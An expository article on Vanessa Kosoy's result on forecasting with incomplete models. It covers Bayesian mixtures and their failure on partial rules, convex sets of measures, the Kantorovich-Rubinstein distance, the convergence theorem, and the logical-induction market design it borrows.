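# Forecasting with incomplete models through dominant forecasters and trader markets

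## Forecasting when no hypothesis describes the whole environment

Sequence forecasting means predicting the rest of a stream of observations from the part seen so far. The observations may be daily rainfall, the words of a text or an opponent's moves, though the theory mostly works with bits. In the usual Bayesian approach, the forecaster starts with a list of hypotheses, each a full probabilistic description of the stream, and shifts its confidence among them as data come in. This works very well when one hypothesis is right about everything, but it can go wrong permanently when each hypothesis is right about one feature of the stream and wrong about another.

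Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found a way around this problem. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) constructs a forecaster that accepts hypotheses about only part of the stream and whose predictions converge to every one of them that is true. To see what this result adds, we first need to see how the Bayesian method works and exactly where it fails.

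### Measures, histories and mixtures

A probability measure over infinite bit sequences amounts to a table of probabilities for finite beginnings. Let μ(σ) be the probability that the sequence starts with the string σ. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, gives the two conditions the table must satisfy: the empty string has probability 1, and μ(σ) = μ(σ0) + μ(σ1), because a sequence that starts with σ must continue with a 0 or a 1. Any table that satisfies both conditions determines exactly one measure on the infinite sequences, so it also determines the probability of events that no finite string decides, such as "the ones never stop". For example, a fair coin flipped forever gives every string of length n the probability 2⁻ⁿ.

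A measure μ gives forecasts by conditioning on the history. After the string σ, the probability that the next bit is 1 is μ(σ1)/μ(σ), and similar ratios give probabilities for the whole remaining future. Kosoy requires a forecaster to produce, after every finite history, a measure over entire sequences that begin with that history. The simplest forecaster is Bayesian. It picks one measure, the prior, before any data arrive and conditions it on each history it observes.

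In practice the prior is nearly always a mixture. Take a countable list of measures ν₁, ν₂, … and call each one a complete model, since it assigns a probability to everything that could happen. Give each a positive weight, with the weights summing to 1, and average:

ξ(σ) = w₁ν₁(σ) + w₂ν₂(σ) + …

Conditioning ξ on a history multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to the history, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The next forecast is the average of the models' forecasts under the new weights. A model that keeps giving high probability to what happens gains weight relative to the others.

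The most ambitious mixture is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) describes it as a mixture of all computable probability measures, in which a model whose shortest description takes K bits gets the weight 2⁻ᴷ. Every computable model therefore starts with a positive weight, and simpler models start with more.

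### Two settings, two guarantees

Kosoy distinguishes two kinds of guarantees for a forecaster. In the realizable setting, the list of models includes the true environment, the measure μ that generates the observations. The guarantee is then that the forecasts converge to those of someone who knew μ from the start.

For mixtures, this promise rests on a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. The intuition that two forecasters draw together as they see more data goes back at least to Bruno de Finetti in 1937, according to *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability* (2007), but Blackwell and Dubins appear to have given the first general result. Suppose two people with different priors P and Q watch the same stream, and P gives positive probability to every event to which Q does. If Q generates the stream, their forecasts merge with probability 1. QuantEcon's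 lecture *Merging of Opinions* states this in total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two measures give to any event, where the events range over the entire future and not just the next observation.

A mixture meets the condition automatically. For every event E, ξ(E) is at least wᵢνᵢ(E), so any event that is possible under some model on the list is possible under the mixture. No other assumption is needed, so the observations can be dependent and their statistics can drift over time, as *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (2009) notes for model classes in general. But the condition on possible events is essentially indispensable, since *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that merging fails without it.

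The 1962 theorem's condition is also easier to violate than it looks. QuantEcon simulates two agents who watch the same coin, one starting with a probability of heads of 1/9 and the other with 8/9. The coin lands heads 65% of the time. The agents' forecasts for the next flip both approach 0.65, and over 600 flips the total variation distance between their views of the whole future falls from 0.99 to 0.23. Yet the theorem does not cover this run, because both agents spread their priors smoothly over all possible biases and so give probability zero to the frequency of heads settling at exactly 0.65. QuantEcon needs a separate result about such coin models to explain why the agents agree anyway.

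The unrealizable setting drops the assumption about μ. The sequence can be anything, and the guarantee is that in the long run the forecaster does as well as any model on the list. A forecaster loses −log₂ p bits whenever something happens to which it gave probability p, so it loses nothing if it was certain of the outcome and one bit if it gave the outcome probability 1/2. Since ξ(σ) ≥ wᵢνᵢ(σ) for every string σ, taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total loss never exceeds that of model νᵢ by more than log₂(1/wᵢ) bits. For a model with a prior weight of one in a thousand, the excess is at most about ten bits on any sequence, however long.

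Neither guarantee is quite what one wants. Realizability is rarely believable, because it requires the environment to be simpler than its observer. Kosoy points out that a forecaster always takes more computation than any of the models it uses, so those models can't include anything as complicated as the forecaster itself, such as other forecasters. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy connected this difficulty to embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the physical world they are trying to model.

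The guarantee for the unrealizable setting holds in every environment, but usually only for short-range forecasts. A prediction a thousand steps ahead can be scored only a thousand steps later, so a history of ten thousand observations contains just ten separate trials of such predictions. A Bayesian mixture in the realizable setting does not have this problem. The time it takes to find the right model depends on that model's prior weight, but once the mixture is close to it in total variation, forecasts of any range become reliable. Kosoy's project is largely an attempt to extend this advantage to environments that no model on the list fully describes.

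Another weakness of a promise to do as well as the best model on the list is that the best model may be poor.

### A true rule that the mixture never learns

Suppose that the bits come in pairs and that the list has two complete models. Under model A, the first bit of each pair is a fair coin flip and the second bit copies it. Under model B, the first bit is always 0 and the second bit is a fair coin flip. The actual sequence is all zeros, so the second bit always copies the first, and the first bit is always 0. Each model contains one of these rules and treats the other bit as a coin flip.

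Suppose a mixture starts with equal weights on models A and B, and the first bit of a pair is 0. Model A gave this probability 1/2 and model B gave it probability 1, so the weights go from 1/2 and 1/2 to 1/4 and 1/2, which rescale to 1/3 and 2/3. The mixture's probability that the second bit will copy the first is now 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. The second bit is also 0. Model A gave this probability 1 and model B gave it 1/2, so both weights become 1/3 and rescale to 1/2, their starting value.

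| Point within each pair | Weight of A | Weight of B | Mixture's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first bit | 1/2 | 1/2 | first bit is 0: 3/4 |
| After the first bit (0) | 1/3 | 2/3 | second bit copies it: 2/3 |
| After the second bit (0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | next first bit is 0: 3/4 |

The cycle repeats in every pair. After a million pairs without an exception to either rule, the mixture still assigns probability 2/3 to a copy and 3/4 to a pair opening with 0. Unequal priors change these probabilities but still leave them the same from pair to pair. If model A begins with weight p, the probability of a copy once the first bit of a pair is known is always 1/(2 − p), which depends only on the prior.

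This is consistent with the guarantee for the unrealizable case. Model A has a log loss of one bit per pair, all on the first bit, and Model B has the same loss, all on the second. The mixture's loss is log₂(4/3) + log₂(3/2), which is also one bit, so it does as well as either model. A forecaster that used both rules would have zero loss. The merging-of-opinions result does not apply, because the true environment gives probability 1 to "zeros for ever", while A and B both give that event probability 0. The total variation distance between the mixture and the truth is therefore 1 at the start and remains 1 after any number of zeros.

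The problem gets worse if the bits come in threes, again all zeros. In each group, model A predicts a coin flip, then a copy of the first bit, then another coin flip. Model B predicts a 0, then a coin flip, then a 0. A gives each group probability 1/4 and B gives it 1/2, so the odds in favour of B double with every group. After ten groups, A has about a thousandth of the weight, and the mixture's probability that the second bit copies the first has fallen almost to 1/2. The mixture has moved away from the copying rule, which never failed, because A predicted the other two bits worse than B did.

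Adding the missing combination to the original pair as a model C, "always 0", repairs this, even if C has a prior weight of only 1/1000. Each pair of zeros doubles C's odds against A and B together, so C holds about half the weight after ten pairs and 99.9% after twenty. But this works by making the problem realizable again, which can take a very long list of models. With a hundred candidate rules for the first bit and a hundred for the second, the list needs ten thousand complete models to cover every combination, where two hundred separate rules would do.

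Solomonoff's mixture escapes the expense, in principle, by having every computable combination on its list already. It would learn the all-zero sequence without trouble, and *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a survey of the subject, treats convergence on all computable patterns as a natural test of whether a predictor is universal. The difficulty comes back when part of the stream follows no computable law. Hutter put the case on a list of open problems in 2009: a binary sequence in which every bit at an even position repeats the bit before it, and which is otherwise incomputable. Any child, he remarked, would soon notice the repetition and predict the even bits perfectly, yet nobody knew whether Solomonoff induction would. (For the ordinary form of the mixture the answer turned out to be no, on some such sequences, as Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) showed in *Universal Prediction of Selected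 Bits*.)

In the two-model example, the coin flips cause the problem. Someone who has noticed that the second bit copies the first may have no opinion about the first bit, but a complete model must assign it a probability, and the Bayesian update can then lower the whole model's weight because of that probability. The alternative is to leave out the coin flips and use two separate hypotheses, "the second bit copies the first" and "the first bit is 0", each of which makes no other claims. The forecaster should learn both. If it does, it gives a pair of zeros a probability close to 1, although neither hypothesis describes the whole sequence. Formally, each partial hypothesis is an incomplete model, a convex set of probability measures, here the set of all measures under which the rule holds.

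The same situation arises outside toy sequences. Kusum's example is online classification, in which a predictor receives an input, guesses its label and then sees the right answer. A rule that determines the label from the input may be learnable even if an adversary picks the inputs, so a theory of prediction should not require the predictor to model the adversary first.

### From minimax regret to a prediction market

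Kosoy came to partial hypotheses through a problem about several agents. A Bayesian agent learns to predict the other agents in its environment if its prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives their policies positive probability. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, describe how hard it is to find a large class of policies that also contains the best responses to that class. Their solution uses reflective oracles, idealized devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. Kosoy thought this was real progress but doubted it was the final answer, partly because the results need every agent to use the same oracle, and there are many to choose from.

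An earlier forum post by Kosoy took a different approach. An agent cannot simulate another agent of equal power, but it may still be able to observe facts about the other's behavior, and an incomplete model can record only those facts. The model leaves the rest as Knightian uncertainty, the economists' term for uncertainty without probabilities. The post's smallest example is a model in which two bits differ, with no probability assigned to which of them is 1.

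To choose actions with such a model, the post's agent used the minimax regret rule associated with the statistician Leonard Savage. A strategy's regret under a measure is the gap between what it earns and what the best strategy for that measure would have earned. The agent picks the strategy whose largest regret over all the measures in the set is smallest. A Bayesian can update after each observation and choose again without contradicting its earlier plan, but an agent that minimizes regret over the updated set may contradict its own. The post therefore had the agent fix its whole policy in advance.

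The next proposal dropped the special decision rule. The agent would maximize expected utility in the ordinary way, but it would take its probabilities from the prices of an internal prediction market instead of updating a prior. Traders in this market would bet on behalf of the incomplete models. The design came from logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that have not yet been proved or refuted. Kosoy hoped that a simple incomplete model, once learned, could support long-range plans even in an arbitrarily complex environment.

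The proof appeared on the forum in stages. *A measure-theoretic generalization of logical induction* (Kosoy, 18 January 2017) made the market independent of logic. A later post allowed random observations instead of a fixed sequence, and another added incomplete models and proved the convergence theorem for observations that are points in closed, bounded regions of Euclidean space. The May 2017 paper stated the theorem for a wider class of observations and renamed the market a "forecaster" and its traders "gamblers".

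MIRI announced the result in *New paper* on 27 June 2018, presenting it as evidence that the techniques of logical induction are useful for sequence prediction that doesn't involve logic. MIRI added that an agent using incomplete models can make predictions about environments as complex as itself or more complex. This describes the theorem fairly, since the theorem puts no limit on the complexity of the true environment. The theorem doesn't cover running the forecaster on a computer, because Kosoy's paper deliberately leaves computational complexity out of the analysis.

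## Incomplete models and the convergence theorem

Kosoy's theorem concerns an infinite sequence of observations, numbered from 0. Each observation comes from a set fixed in advance, which can differ from step to step. The set can be finite or, for example, a closed interval of real numbers. The paper's general condition is that each set be a compact Polish space. Stating the theorem requires definitions of a forecaster and an incomplete model, a distance between the two, and a rule for what a model implies after some observations have been made.

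### Forecasters and sets of measures

In the paper's Definition 1, a forecaster is a family of functions F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on, where Fₙ maps each history y of n observations to a measure over the sequences that begin with y. The functions must be measurable, which is automatic when the observation sets are finite. Definition 1 doesn't require Fₙ and Fₙ₊₁ to be consistent with each other, as Bayesian conditioning does. For example, a Bayesian who gives a 30% chance of rain on Friday must expect tomorrow's forecast for Friday to be 30% on average.

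An incomplete model is a convex set M of probability measures over infinite sequences. Convex means that if μ and ν belong to M, then so does every mixture tμ + (1 − t)ν with t between 0 and 1. The paper gives three examples.

The first example is the copying rule from Hutter's open problem. Bits are numbered from 0 here, so each odd-numbered bit copies the one before it. M contains every measure that gives all these repetitions probability 1. One such measure puts all its probability on the all-zeros sequence, another makes each even-numbered bit a fair coin flip, and a third sets the even-numbered bits to the binary digits of π.

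In the second example, each observation is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the rule is that it is always odd. M contains the measures that assign all the probability to 1 and 3 at every step. The split between them can be anything and can depend on the past.

The third has observations 0, 1 and 2, each with probability at least 0.1 at every step. Kosoy interprets this as a noisy sensor that reports the state of some process with probability 0.7 and otherwise outputs a uniformly random symbol. If the process is in state i with probability qᵢ, the sensor shows i with probability 0.7qᵢ + 0.1. Conversely, any probabilities pᵢ that sum to 1 and are all at least 0.1 arise this way, with qᵢ = (pᵢ − 0.1)/0.7. So the model contains exactly the streams that such a sensor could produce, with any underlying process.

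The sensor's rule illustrates why these sets are convex. It requires μ(yi) ≥ 0.1 μ(y) for every history y and every symbol i. Both sides are linear in μ, so if two measures satisfy the inequality, any mixture of them does too. Kusum makes the same observation about bit sequences, where a rule for the next bit is a pair of bounds on the probability of a 1, since every closed convex set of distributions on two outcomes is an interval. Three outcomes allow more shapes. The distributions on {0, 1, 2} form a triangle, and those that satisfy the sensor's rule form a smaller triangle inside it, with sides 0.7 times as long.

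Some natural hypotheses are not convex, such as "the stream consists of independent flips of one coin of unknown bias." In an equal mixture of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time, the first flip is heads with probability 0.5, but after one head the second flip is heads with probability 0.82, so the flips are not independent. Kosoy points out that adding the mixtures does not weaken the theorem's guarantee, because the guarantee for a set of measures carries over to the smallest convex set that contains it.

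### Two kinds of uncertainty in one object

Each member of M is an ordinary probability measure, but M assigns no probabilities to the members themselves. This is why Kosoy describes an incomplete model as a hybrid of probabilistic and Knightian uncertainty. In the sensor example, the uncertainty about the random symbols is probabilistic, and the uncertainty about the behavior of the process is Knightian.

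The economist Daniel Ellsberg's urn has the same structure, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses it to separate the two. The urn holds ninety marbles, thirty of them red and the rest blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Red has probability 1/3, while blue could have any probability from 0 to 2/3. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "not red" than on "not blue". No single probability measure supports both preferences, since the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the reverse. A set of measures can represent someone who prefers known odds.

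Convexity fits this reading, because if the environment could follow either μ or ν, a coin toss at the start could also decide which one it follows.

The forecast, however, is always a single measure. Even if the copying rule is the only model on the list, the forecaster still has to give some probability to the next even-numbered bit being 1, and the model doesn't constrain that probability.

### A distance between forecasts

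To say that a forecast approaches a model, one needs a distance between probability measures. Kosoy starts from a distance ρ between sequences and considers functions f that assign a number to each sequence, which one can think of as payoffs. The size of a function is its largest absolute value plus its steepest slope:

‖f‖ = max |f(x)| + sup |f(x) − f(x′)| / ρ(x, x′)

The distance between two measures is then the largest gap in expected payoff that a function of size at most 1 can produce:

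d(μ, ν) = sup { E_μ[f] − E_ν[f] : ‖f‖ ≤ 1 }

The distance from a forecast to a set M is the smallest distance (strictly, the infimum) from the forecast to any member of M.

The case of two outcomes, 0 and 1, at distance 1 from each other, is easy to work out. Let one forecast give outcome 1 the probability p and the other give it q. The gap in expected payoff is (p − q)(f(1) − f(0)), so the best f makes the difference D = f(1) − f(0) as large as its size allows. For a given D, the largest absolute value of f is smallest when the two values are −D/2 and D/2. The size is then D/2 + D, which reaches 1 at D = 2/3. Hence

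d = (2/3)|p − q|

and forecasts of 90% and 60% are 0.2 apart.

The paper calls d the Kantorovich-Rubinstein metric, and a footnote notes that the usual definition differs slightly. In the classification by Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009), *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, the norm above defines the Dudley metric, while the Kantorovich metric limits only the slope of f and not the size of its values. The Kantorovich distance is the least effort needed to rearrange one distribution into the other, where effort is the mass moved times the distance it travels. *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (Panaretos and Zemel, 2018) traces this idea to the eighteenth-century problem of moving a pile of earth into a pit of a different shape. In the two-outcome case, a mass of |p − q| moves a distance of 1, so the Kantorovich distance is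 |p − q|, and d is two thirds of that. Whenever no two points are more than 1 apart, d lies between two thirds of the Kantorovich distance and the whole of it, so a sequence of forecasts that converges in one converges in the other.

Both versions have an important property for forecasting, which is that two forecasts that assign probability 1 to different outcomes are close if the outcomes are close. In the paper's version, the same calculation as before shows that if the outcomes are r apart, the forecasts are 2r/(r + 2) apart. This distance is 2/3 for r = 1 and nearly r for small r.

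### Restarting the metric at each step

The natural metric on sequences is ρ(x, x′) = 2⁻ᵐ, where m is the first position at which x and x′ differ, so two sequences are close if they agree for a long time. After n observations, a forecaster gives all its probability to sequences that share the same first n entries. Any two of those sequences are within 2⁻ⁿ of each other, so any two possible forecasts are too. After twenty observations, that distance is less than one millionth. A forecaster that was certain the copying rule would fail on the next bit would still count as converging to the copying rule. Kosoy shows that the same thing happens with any fixed metric on sequences, so a convergence theorem stated with one would be vacuous.

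The remedy is a new metric ρₙ for each step. The one the paper uses for bits is

ρₙ(x, x′) = 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ, with m again the first position at which they differ.

After n observations, a difference that first appears in the next observation counts as 1, one that first appears a step later counts as 1/2, then 1/4, and so on. At step n + 1 the scale resets. Kosoy remarks that when the set of possible observations is the same at every step, rescaling is needed only because of the notation. If a forecast covered only the future and left out the known past, a single metric would be enough.

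The choice of ρₙ matters, however, because it determines how far ahead the forecasts have to be good. Suppose a forecast is right about everything up to k steps past the next observation, and then gives probability 1 to a bit that the model rules out. With the halving metric, r is 2⁻ᵏ. For k = 0 the forecast is 2/3 away from the model. For k = 10 it is only about 0.001 away, although it is entirely wrong about that bit. If each step shrinks the distance by a factor of 0.99 instead, the same error at k = 69 still has r ≈ 1/2 and puts the forecast about 0.4 away. The metrics can also be chosen so that, after n observations, a difference anywhere in the next n counts in full.

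The theorem allows any sequence of metrics, but the forecaster depends on the sequence, and one built for the halving metric is not guaranteed to do well under another. Kosoy informally describes choosing the sequence as choosing how far ahead the forecast must be reliable. However far ahead that is, the convergence is still weaker than convergence in total variation.

### What a model implies after a history

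A forecast made after a history y should be compared with what M implies given y, and this calls for a version of conditional probability for sets. When the observation sets are finite, the answer is to condition each member of M on y, leave out the members that gave y probability zero, and add any limit points:

Mₙ(y) = closure of { μ(· | y) : μ ∈ M, μ(y) > 0 }

Apart from the closure, this is the standard way to update a set of probabilities, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

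If the observations are real numbers, every exact history may have probability zero, and conditioning on it then needs more care. The paper's Definition 2 therefore doesn't prescribe one particular set. It accepts any family of sets Mₙ(y) that satisfies three conditions, and calls such a family a regular upper bound:

1. The graph is closed. If histories y₁, y₂, … approach y, and measures μ₁, μ₂, …, each μᵢ taken from Mₙ(yᵢ), approach μ, then μ belongs to Mₙ(y). With finite observation sets this just means that each Mₙ(y) contains its limit points.
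2. Each Mₙ(y) is convex.
3. For every μ in M, the conditional measure μ(· | y) belongs to Mₙ(y), for all histories y except a set to which μ gives probability zero.

The third condition ensures that if M is true, the correct forecast is always in the conditional set. The other two are regularity conditions used in the proof. The definition allows the sets to be too large, which is why Kosoy speaks of an upper bound. If Mₙ(y) contained every probability measure, all three conditions would hold, every forecast would be at distance zero from it, and the theorem would be trivially true. The theorem is therefore more informative when the conditional sets are smaller. For finite observation sets, the formula above gives the smallest family that qualifies. For observations in closed, bounded regions of Euclidean space, Kosoy obtains a valid family by conditioning on smaller and smaller balls around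 the history and taking limits.

A third construction covers rules that, like the copying rule, fix the distribution of the next observation at certain times. Here Mₙ(y) can be the set of all measures that start from y and obey the rule from then on. This family differs from the smallest family on histories where a copy has already failed. No member of M gives such a history any probability, so the smallest family's set is empty there, while this family's set contains measures under which every later copy succeeds. The choice between them doesn't affect the theorem, because a stream from an environment that satisfies the rule never has such a history.

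### A model that never narrows

The conditional sets need not shrink as data come in. For example, let M be the set of all mixtures that put weight t on a coin with probability 0.9 of heads and weight 1 − t on a coin with probability 0.1 of heads. After a history with h heads and k tails, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds t/(1 − t) by 9ʰ⁻ᵏ.

After ten heads in a row that factor is about 3.5 billion. The member that began with equal weights now puts almost all its weight on the 0.9 coin. But M also has a member that began with odds of 3.5 billion to one against that coin, and it now has equal weights. For any final weight between 0 and 1, some initial weight leads to it. Conditioning therefore changes the individual members but leaves the set unchanged. Mₙ(y) always consists of every mixture of the two coins, and its probabilities for heads on the next flip range from 0.1 to 0.9.

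Now suppose that the true environment is the 0.9 coin and that M is the only model on the list. M is true, but converging to it is a weak requirement. After a million flips, nine tenths of them heads, a forecaster may still give the next flip a 50% chance of heads. However, it must treat the flips as related. In every mixture of the two coins, the probability of two heads in a row is the probability of one head minus 0.09, so a forecaster that gives one head a 50% chance must give two heads about 41%, compared with 25% for a fair coin.

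The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the general phenomenon belief inertia. If someone's probabilities for a hypothesis span the whole range from 0 to 1, no evidence short of a proof or refutation can narrow them. The philosopher Isaac Levi discussed the problem in 1980. The statistician Peter Walley was untroubled by it and regarded complete ignorance as a trivial model from which one shouldn't expect much. He added that a slightly narrower set of priors can lead to reasonable conclusions.

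Both responses carry over to the coins. The direct remedy is to list the 0.9 coin as a model of its own. Its conditional set is then a single measure, so the forecasts have to converge to that coin if it is the true one. Keeping M on the list does no harm. Walley's remedy is to keep only the mixtures with weights between 0.01 and 0.99. Once there have been five more heads than tails, every updated weight on the 0.9 coin is above 0.998, and the set closes in on that coin. The theorem's conclusion still holds when the pure 0.9 coin is the true one, even though this smaller set excludes it, because the set includes the equal mixture, and anything that happens with probability 1 under the equal mixture also happens with probability 1 under each of the two coins.

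Conditioning can even widen the set of probabilities that a model allows. Suppose bits come in groups of three. The second bit is a fair coin flip, the third can have any distribution that doesn't depend on the flip, and the first is 1 exactly when the other two will agree. Before the group begins, every member of the model assigns probability 1/2 to the second bit being 1. If the first bit is 1, that probability becomes whatever the member assigned to the third bit being 1, which is unconstrained. The model therefore fixes the second bit's probability two steps ahead but not one step ahead, so the constraint on a forecast can loosen as the event approaches. Philosophers call this dilation and disagree about whether it is a defect in using sets of probabilities.

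### The theorem

With these definitions, Kosoy's main result, Theorem 1, reads as follows. Let H be a countable collection of incomplete models. For every M in H and every n, let Mₙ be a regular upper bound for M given the first n observations. Let dₙ be the Kantorovich-Rubinstein distance built from the metric ρₙ. Then some forecaster F has this property: for every M in H, every μ in M, and μ-almost every sequence x,

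dₙ( Fₙ(x₀ … xₙ₋₁), Mₙ(x₀ … xₙ₋₁) ) → 0 as n → ∞.

Much of the theorem's content is in the order of its quantifiers. The theorem first fixes the list of models, the conditional sets and the metrics, and then gives one forecaster that works for every model on the list. The environment μ comes last and can be any member of any of those models.

The family H may be infinite, but it must be countable, so it cannot contain a separate model for every possible coin bias. Incomplete models offer a way around this restriction. For each pair of rational numbers l < u, H can include the model "at every step, the probability of heads is between l and u", since there are only countably many such pairs. A coin with bias 1/√2, about 0.7071, satisfies the models for 0.70 to 0.71, 0.707 to 0.708, and infinitely many narrower intervals. Forecasts that converge to each of these models must converge to the correct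 probability for the next flip, although no model in H describes the coin exactly. The same method works for rules that start late. If H includes "the copying rule holds from pair N on" for every N, the forecaster will learn the rule even if it fails any finite number of times first.

The theorem guarantees convergence on almost every sequence, meaning that the exceptions have probability zero under the true environment. A coin with a 0.9 chance of heads could land tails for ever, and the theorem doesn't cover the forecasts in that case. For rules without randomness, such as copying, there are no exceptions. If a sequence x obeys the rule, then the measure μ that gives x probability 1 belongs to M. The forecasts converge with μ-probability 1, so they must converge on x, because x has all the probability. They therefore converge on every sequence that obeys the rule, however it was produced.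 Kusum uses this argument to extend the result from almost every sequence to every sequence.

Several incomplete models can be true of the same stream, whereas at most one of two or more different complete models can be the true environment. The all-zero sequence satisfies both of the rules that the Bayesian mixture failed to learn, and a forecaster with these rules on its list converges to both. If, before a pair, it gives the copying rule probability ε₁ of failing and the first-bit rule probability ε₂, then it gives the pair 00 probability at least 1 − ε₁ − ε₂. This bound tends to 1, whereas the mixture's probability for 00 stayed at 1/2. More generally, one can add every intersection of finitely many models to the list. The list remains countable, and a measure that belongs to several models also belongs to their intersection.

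The theorem also covers environments that react to the forecasts, provided they satisfy M. Once F is fixed, an environment that chooses each observation based on the forecast is still a probability measure over sequences. For instance, suppose every even-numbered bit is whichever value the forecaster considered less likely, and every odd-numbered bit copies the one before. The forecaster predicts the even bits badly forever, but it learns the copying rule. Lattimore and colleagues showed that ordinary Solomonoff induction fails on a sequence of this type. As Kusum notes, they chose the unconstrained bits by consulting the mixture's own predictions. A model on the list can't refer to the forecasts in this way, because the list has to be complete before the forecaster exists.

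Kosoy places the result between the two standard settings and calls it "partially realizable" and "partially unrealizable". The environment must satisfy some model on the list, as in the first setting, but an adversary may choose any environment that satisfies that model, as in the second. A model that leaves more open is easier to satisfy, but the forecaster gains less from learning it. For example, the set of all measures is always a true model, but the forecaster learns nothing from it.

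### The copying rule again

For the copying rule with the halving metric, the theorem implies that the forecaster learns to predict copying any fixed number of pairs ahead. For any fixed k, after 2n observations, the forecaster's probability that the second bit will copy the first in the pair k pairs ahead tends to 1 as n grows. The same is true halfway through a pair, after 2n + 1 observations.

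A test function equal to c when the copy succeeds and −c when it fails shows why this holds and how the guarantee weakens for pairs further ahead. Two sequences that disagree about whether the copy k pairs ahead succeeds must first differ no later than the last bit of that pair, so they are at least 2⁻⁽²ᵏ⁺¹⁾ apart. This limits how large c can be, so a forecast at distance d from the model assigns failure a probability of at most d(1 + 4ᵏ⁺¹)/2. Suppose the forecaster is within 0.01 of the model and a new pair is about to begin.

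| Pair | Highest probability of a failed copy at distance 0.01 |
|---|---|
| The one about to begin | 2.5% |
| One pair later | 8.5% |
| Two pairs later | 32.5% |
| Three or more pairs later | no limit |

For each pair further ahead, the distance must be about four times smaller to give the same assurance. Since the distance tends to zero, the assurance eventually holds for any fixed number of pairs ahead. But at any given time, the theorem doesn't constrain the forecasts past some horizon, and there the forecaster may have no expectation that the second bit will copy the first.

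Kosoy notes that existing methods for combining experts that predict only on some rounds already covered the copying rule when the task is to predict only the next observation. Those methods don't cover the odd-number rule or the noisy sensor, which describe properties of every observation but leave its exact distribution open. If the odd-number rule is true, the forecaster's probability for an even number tends to zero. If the noisy sensor model is true, then for any number below 0.1, the forecaster's probability for each of the three symbols eventually stays above that number, and it can divide the remaining 0.7 among them in any way.

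## The market design taken from logical induction

Kosoy adapted the market from *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which deals with uncertainty about mathematics. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow such uncertainty, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B, and every statement implies every mathematical truth. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2. For someone who hasn't computed the digit, 10% seems a more reasonable probability.

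### Prices, theorems and traders

Logical induction replaces perfect consistency with a weaker requirement, roughly that nobody should be able to make unlimited money by betting against the probabilities. On each day n, the method gives every sentence of a formal language a price between 0 and 1. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents stands for a probability of 75%. In the algorithm described below, only finitely many sentences have a price above zero on any day, so a computer can write the day's prices as a finite list.

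A deductive process is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ and so on, that gradually reveals which sentences are true. In the paper's main example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. A world is any assignment of "true" or "false" to all the sentences. A world is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence in Dₙ true and treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly.

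Plausible worlds give a way to value shares that may never pay out. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but settle neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once "φ or ψ" appears in Dₙ, at least one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10 in each and the trader is at least $5 ahead.

A trader is a rule that produces a trading strategy for each day. The strategy gives the number of shares to buy or sell as a function of all prices so far, including that day's. For example, a strategy can compare the price of φ with the price of "not not φ", which must have the same truth value. If φ is cheaper by δ, the strategy buys δ shares of φ and sells δ shares of "not not φ". If φ is more expensive by δ, it does the opposite. In both cases it gains δ² dollars, whether φ is true or false. A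 trader is efficiently computable if a program can output its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time largely for convenience, and note that a stricter limit would give a less capable method that runs faster.

Strategies must also be continuous, so that a tiny change in the prices changes the trades only slightly. This is needed because today's prices depend on the trades, which depend on today's prices. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If a trader could buy it at every price below 50 cents and sell it at every price from 50 cents up, no price would balance the trades. A continuous strategy that buys at some prices and sells at others must do neither at some price in between. If there is one such sentence for each day, the price of the nth sentence on day n converges to 50 cents.

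A trader's total holdings have a value on each day in each world that is plausible on that day. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and worlds, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

For instance, suppose a market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem first appears in the deductive process on day 10, the trader has bought nine shares before then, so it is never down more than $4.50 in any plausible world. From day 10 on, every plausible world values each share at $1, so the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit, and the market therefore fails the criterion.

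The same reasoning shows why a market that meets the criterion has sensible prices. If a sentence's price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at each high, gaining 20 cents per swing without ever holding more than one share. Prices must therefore settle down. Similarly, suppose a program can quickly write out a list of theorems whose proofs are very long. If the price of the nth theorem on day n kept falling below 95 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, collect $1 and start again. This price therefore tends to $1, possibly long before a proof arrives. Kosoy's convergence theorem uses a similar argument, with a gambler that profits whenever the forecast strays from a true incomplete model.

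### The three parts of the algorithm

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such a market exists by constructing one from three subroutines, which they call MarketMaker, Budgeter and TradingFirm.

MarketMaker takes a single trading strategy for day n and the prices of all earlier days, and returns prices for day n at which the strategy gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. These gains add up to less than $1 over all days, so MarketMaker alone is enough to keep any one trader from exploiting the market.

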